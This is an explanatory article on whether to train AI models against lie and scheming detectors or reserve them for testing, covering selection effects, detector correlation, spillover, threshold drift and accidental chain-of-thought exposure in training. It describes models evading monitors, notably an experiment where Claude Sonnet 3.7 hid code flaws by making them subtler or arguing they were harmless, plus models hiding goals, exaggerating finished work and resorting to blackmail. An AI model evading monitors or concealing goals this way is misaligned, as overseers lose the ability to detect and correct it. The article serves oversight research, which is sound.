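Repeated retesting can also select for models whose problems the detector misses, even if its scores never enter the reward. Suppose a developer keeps adjusting and retesting a model that failed. If each adjustment has a 2% chance of fixing the model and a 10% chance of only hiding the problem from the test, five out of six passes will be false. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic acknowledged that frequent iteration against an evaluation can have a similar effect to training on it directly.

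### When a detector does more good in training

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* gives a way to compare the benefit of training on a detector with the risk. It divides the models that training might produce into three groups: aligned models, with probability *A*; misaligned models that the detector catches, with probability *W*; and misaligned models that it misses, with probability *S*. Training against the detector removes the models it catches, so the other two groups become more likely. Let *R* be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio *A*/*S*. The probability of a misaligned model that the detector misses falls only if

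*R* > 1 + *W*/*A*

In MacDermott's example, *A* is 10%, *W* is 81% and *S* is 9%, if we ignore the aligned model that fails. The next table applies the formula to those figures.

| *R* | What it represents | Aligned | Misaligned and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Caught models all learn to pass | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | Same result as discarding failures and retraining | 53% | 47% |
| 9.1 | Break-even point for the formula | 91% | 9% |

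Training on the detector therefore gives better odds than saving it for testing if *R* is above 1. But training makes an undetected misaligned model less likely than it was at the start only if *R* exceeds 9.1. Saving the detector doesn't make one less likely either, because every misaligned model that passes the test is one the detector misses.

Nobody knows *R* for a real model. The post suggests estimating it by training against some detectors and measuring the result with others, but says the estimate might not carry over to unmeasured kinds of misbehaviour. One reader doubted that researchers could find enough uncorrelated detectors to do this. They also warned that institutions have an incentive to declare success, and that outsiders would find it harder to prove them wrong once training had made the most obvious measuring tool useless.

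Some evidence suggests that *R* can be well above 0.1. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put hidden flaws in code without alerting a monitor. The model used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws when the monitor saw only the code, and to argue that the flaws were harmless when the monitor also saw the reasoning. When the model had to get past both kinds of monitor, reasoning no longer helped it to succeed undetected. Evading several different detectors at once may therefore be much harder than evading any one of them.

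Signals other than lie detectors can also improve behaviour beyond the tests used in training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, had automated researchers devise training methods that improved scores on several safety benchmarks at once. Across 10 alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, the best methods also improved results on a held-out benchmark and in behavioural audits over several turns of conversation. This is good evidence for training on failures that people can see and measure, but weaker evidence about hidden goals, which such benchmarks may not reveal.

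The case for using a detector in training is strongest for frequent faults that each do little harm, such as exaggerated reports of finished work. After the first few hundred examples, a developer learns little more by leaving these faults in place, and fixing them makes the model more useful, including for safety research. With rare lies about a dangerous goal, the developer loses much more by training with the detector, because it gives up the only independent test.

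### Which detectors to reserve

Bronson Schoen, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, argues for reserving for testing the detectors that read something closer to the cause of the behaviour. A developer who trains on a model's answers can still check its chain of thought, and after that its activations. A developer who trains on the activations has nothing closer to the cause left to check, so if the bad behaviour seems to disappear, it may only have become harder to detect. Neel Nanda replies that many methods can use activations, and that a nonlinear probe or a tool that describes activations in words might still work after a linear probe had failed. If he is right, a developer could train on one kind of internal detector and reserve another, but would have to test that the reserved one still works after training.

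Two detectors that look different can still miss the same lies. If each catches 40% of lies, together they could catch between 40% and 80%, or 64% if their errors are independent. Probes that read different layers may share a weakness if they were trained on the same examples.

The most informative figure is therefore the reserved detector's catch rate on lies that the training detector misses. A reserved detector that caught 40% of all lies but only 5% of these would be nearly useless as a final test, because training favours the lies that the training detector misses. The developer can measure this rate first on model organisms and then on lies from a short trial run.

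The reserved detector should also work well on the kind of lie that the final test is meant to rule out. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* similarly recommends matching probes to specific threats. For example, a developer might train with a detector for false claims about completed work and reserve one that performs well on denials of hidden goals.

### Checking that training has not weakened the reserved detector

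Keeping a detector's scores out of the reward doesn't guarantee that the detector will still work after training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that rewarding a model's outputs can also change its chain of thought, an effect called spillover. Similarly, a model that learns to convince one monitor may become more convincing to another, or its honest answers may start to look suspicious.

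To check for this, a developer can run a controlled comparison before the main training run.

1. Measure the reserved detector's TPR, FPR and AUROC on the starting model, using lies that neither detector helped to label.
2. Train one copy of the model with the other detector in the reward, and a second copy in the same way without it.
3. Collect new lies and honest statements from both copies and measure the reserved detector again.
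4. Compare the two copies. A decline in both suggests that ordinary training caused it, while a decline only in the first copy points to the detector in the reward.

With 200 independent lies from each copy and a TPR of about 90%, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 6 percentage points, so detecting a small decline requires more lies. If the first copy has become completely honest, it may not produce enough lies to measure its TPR, and the developer will have to induce some or use model organisms.

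OpenAI carried out part of such a check after discovering that it had accidentally shown the subject model's chain of thought to some of the models that score transcripts for reward. It measured monitorability, or how well a monitor can follow what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected training, and for GPT-5.4 Instant OpenAI also reran the training and found the score unaffected. OpenAI has released data and code for measuring monitorability, which other developers can use for the same kind of comparison.

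Redwood Research's reviewer estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about the affected models, but described a failure it might not reveal. The grader scored 1.5% of the training transcripts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model had mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader had penalised each mention, only 1.5 transcripts in 100,000 would have been affected. The model might have learned to stop mentioning the goal while its average monitorability on ordinary tasks stayed the same. The reviewer considered harm of this general kind unlikely, at perhaps 3%, but a before-and-after check should still include the rare statements that matter most to the safety case.

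### When to set the threshold again

If the reserved detector's TPR has fallen, a new threshold may restore most of it, unless the AUROC has fallen too.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) shows how much a change of training method alone can weaken a monitor. The paper's monitor flags saved versions of a model that have become dangerously misaligned during fine-tuning, rather than detecting lies. The researchers built it on models trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, and its best version missed 1.8% of dangerous versions at an FPR of 2.0%. They then applied the monitor, with the same threshold, to models whose weights had all been trained. The AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93 and false alarms stayed rare, but the monitor missed about 21.5% of dangerous versions. The absence of a flag would have divided the odds that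 a version was dangerous by about 54 with LoRA, but by less than 5 when all the weights were trained.

A developer should therefore set a new threshold whenever the subject model, the training method, the questions or the source of the text changes. A shift in the text can also cause more false alarms, as it did in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. The developer should set the new threshold using statements by the new model that are known to be honest from evidence other than the detector's scores. The developer should fix it before seeing the scores on the questions that decide whether the model passes, because otherwise it will be too easy to choose a threshold that the model happens to meet.

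### Responding to a failure without using up the test

A failed test shows the developer that something needs fixing, but every fix made in response gives the detector some influence over training. Anthropic limits this influence with a three-part arrangement borrowed from ordinary machine learning. Its outer layer of oversight (monitoring during training, audits and monitoring after release) serves as the test set, and nobody develops fixes against it. When this layer reveals a problem, staff build a simple, separate evaluation that recreates the problem and try fixes on that. The training data for the fix come from a third source that resembles neither the test set nor the separate evaluation.

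If a reserved lie detector flagged a model's denial that it favours a certain supplier, the developer could build a behavioural test of the model's recommendations and use it to develop a fix, perhaps by training on examples of impartial advice in other fields. The developer would run the lie detector again, with new questions, only after developing the fix. This is slow, and Anthropic's fix for models that resorted to blackmail took several months. Anthropic has also left some problems alone, such as models reporting suspected wrongdoing to outsiders, because it hasn't studied their causes enough to justify a fix.

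A reserved signal can also enter training by accident. An error gave the programs that calculate rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, and it also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that an earlier error had exposed the chain of thought in a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's episodes.

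Inspecting the exact reward input for 100 random episodes would almost certainly have revealed the error that affected 8% of episodes. It would have had at most a 1% chance of revealing the earlier error, which affected fewer than 0.01%. A 95% chance of finding that one would have required inspecting about 30,000 episodes. Redwood Research suggests checking for such cases automatically by altering only the chain of thought and seeing whether the reward changes. The equivalent check for a lie detector kept out of training is to replace its scores with random numbers and confirm that rewards and data filtering stay the same.

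### What to record for a later safety case

A safety case needs a bound on how many lies the detector misses. A bound measured before training is useful only if readers can see what has happened to the detector since. The developer should record the following as the work proceeds.

- Every detector, grader and data filter that influenced training, what each one could read, and the share of training affected by any error.
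- Any earlier models whose outputs went into the training data, because a new model may inherit habits of concealment from them.
- How the developer kept the detector's test questions out of training. Anthropic does this for public test sets with canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make a document easy to find and exclude.
- Every use of the reserved detector, including failures, with the model version, questions, threshold, result and what the developer changed afterwards.
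- The number of training attempts before the model passed, and how similar they were.
- The detector's error rates before and after training, and how the developer identified the lies used to measure them.

Outside reviewers will also need to know how large the training run was, because even a weak influence can matter if training repeats it often enough. OpenAI left this out of its account of its grading error, saying it was commercially sensitive. Redwood Research's reviewer found OpenAI's conclusion very reasonable assuming any missing facts were favourable, but not at all convincing assuming OpenAI had reported selectively. Before publication, OpenAI shared a draft and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions. Answering such questions is much easier for a developer who has kept the records from the start.
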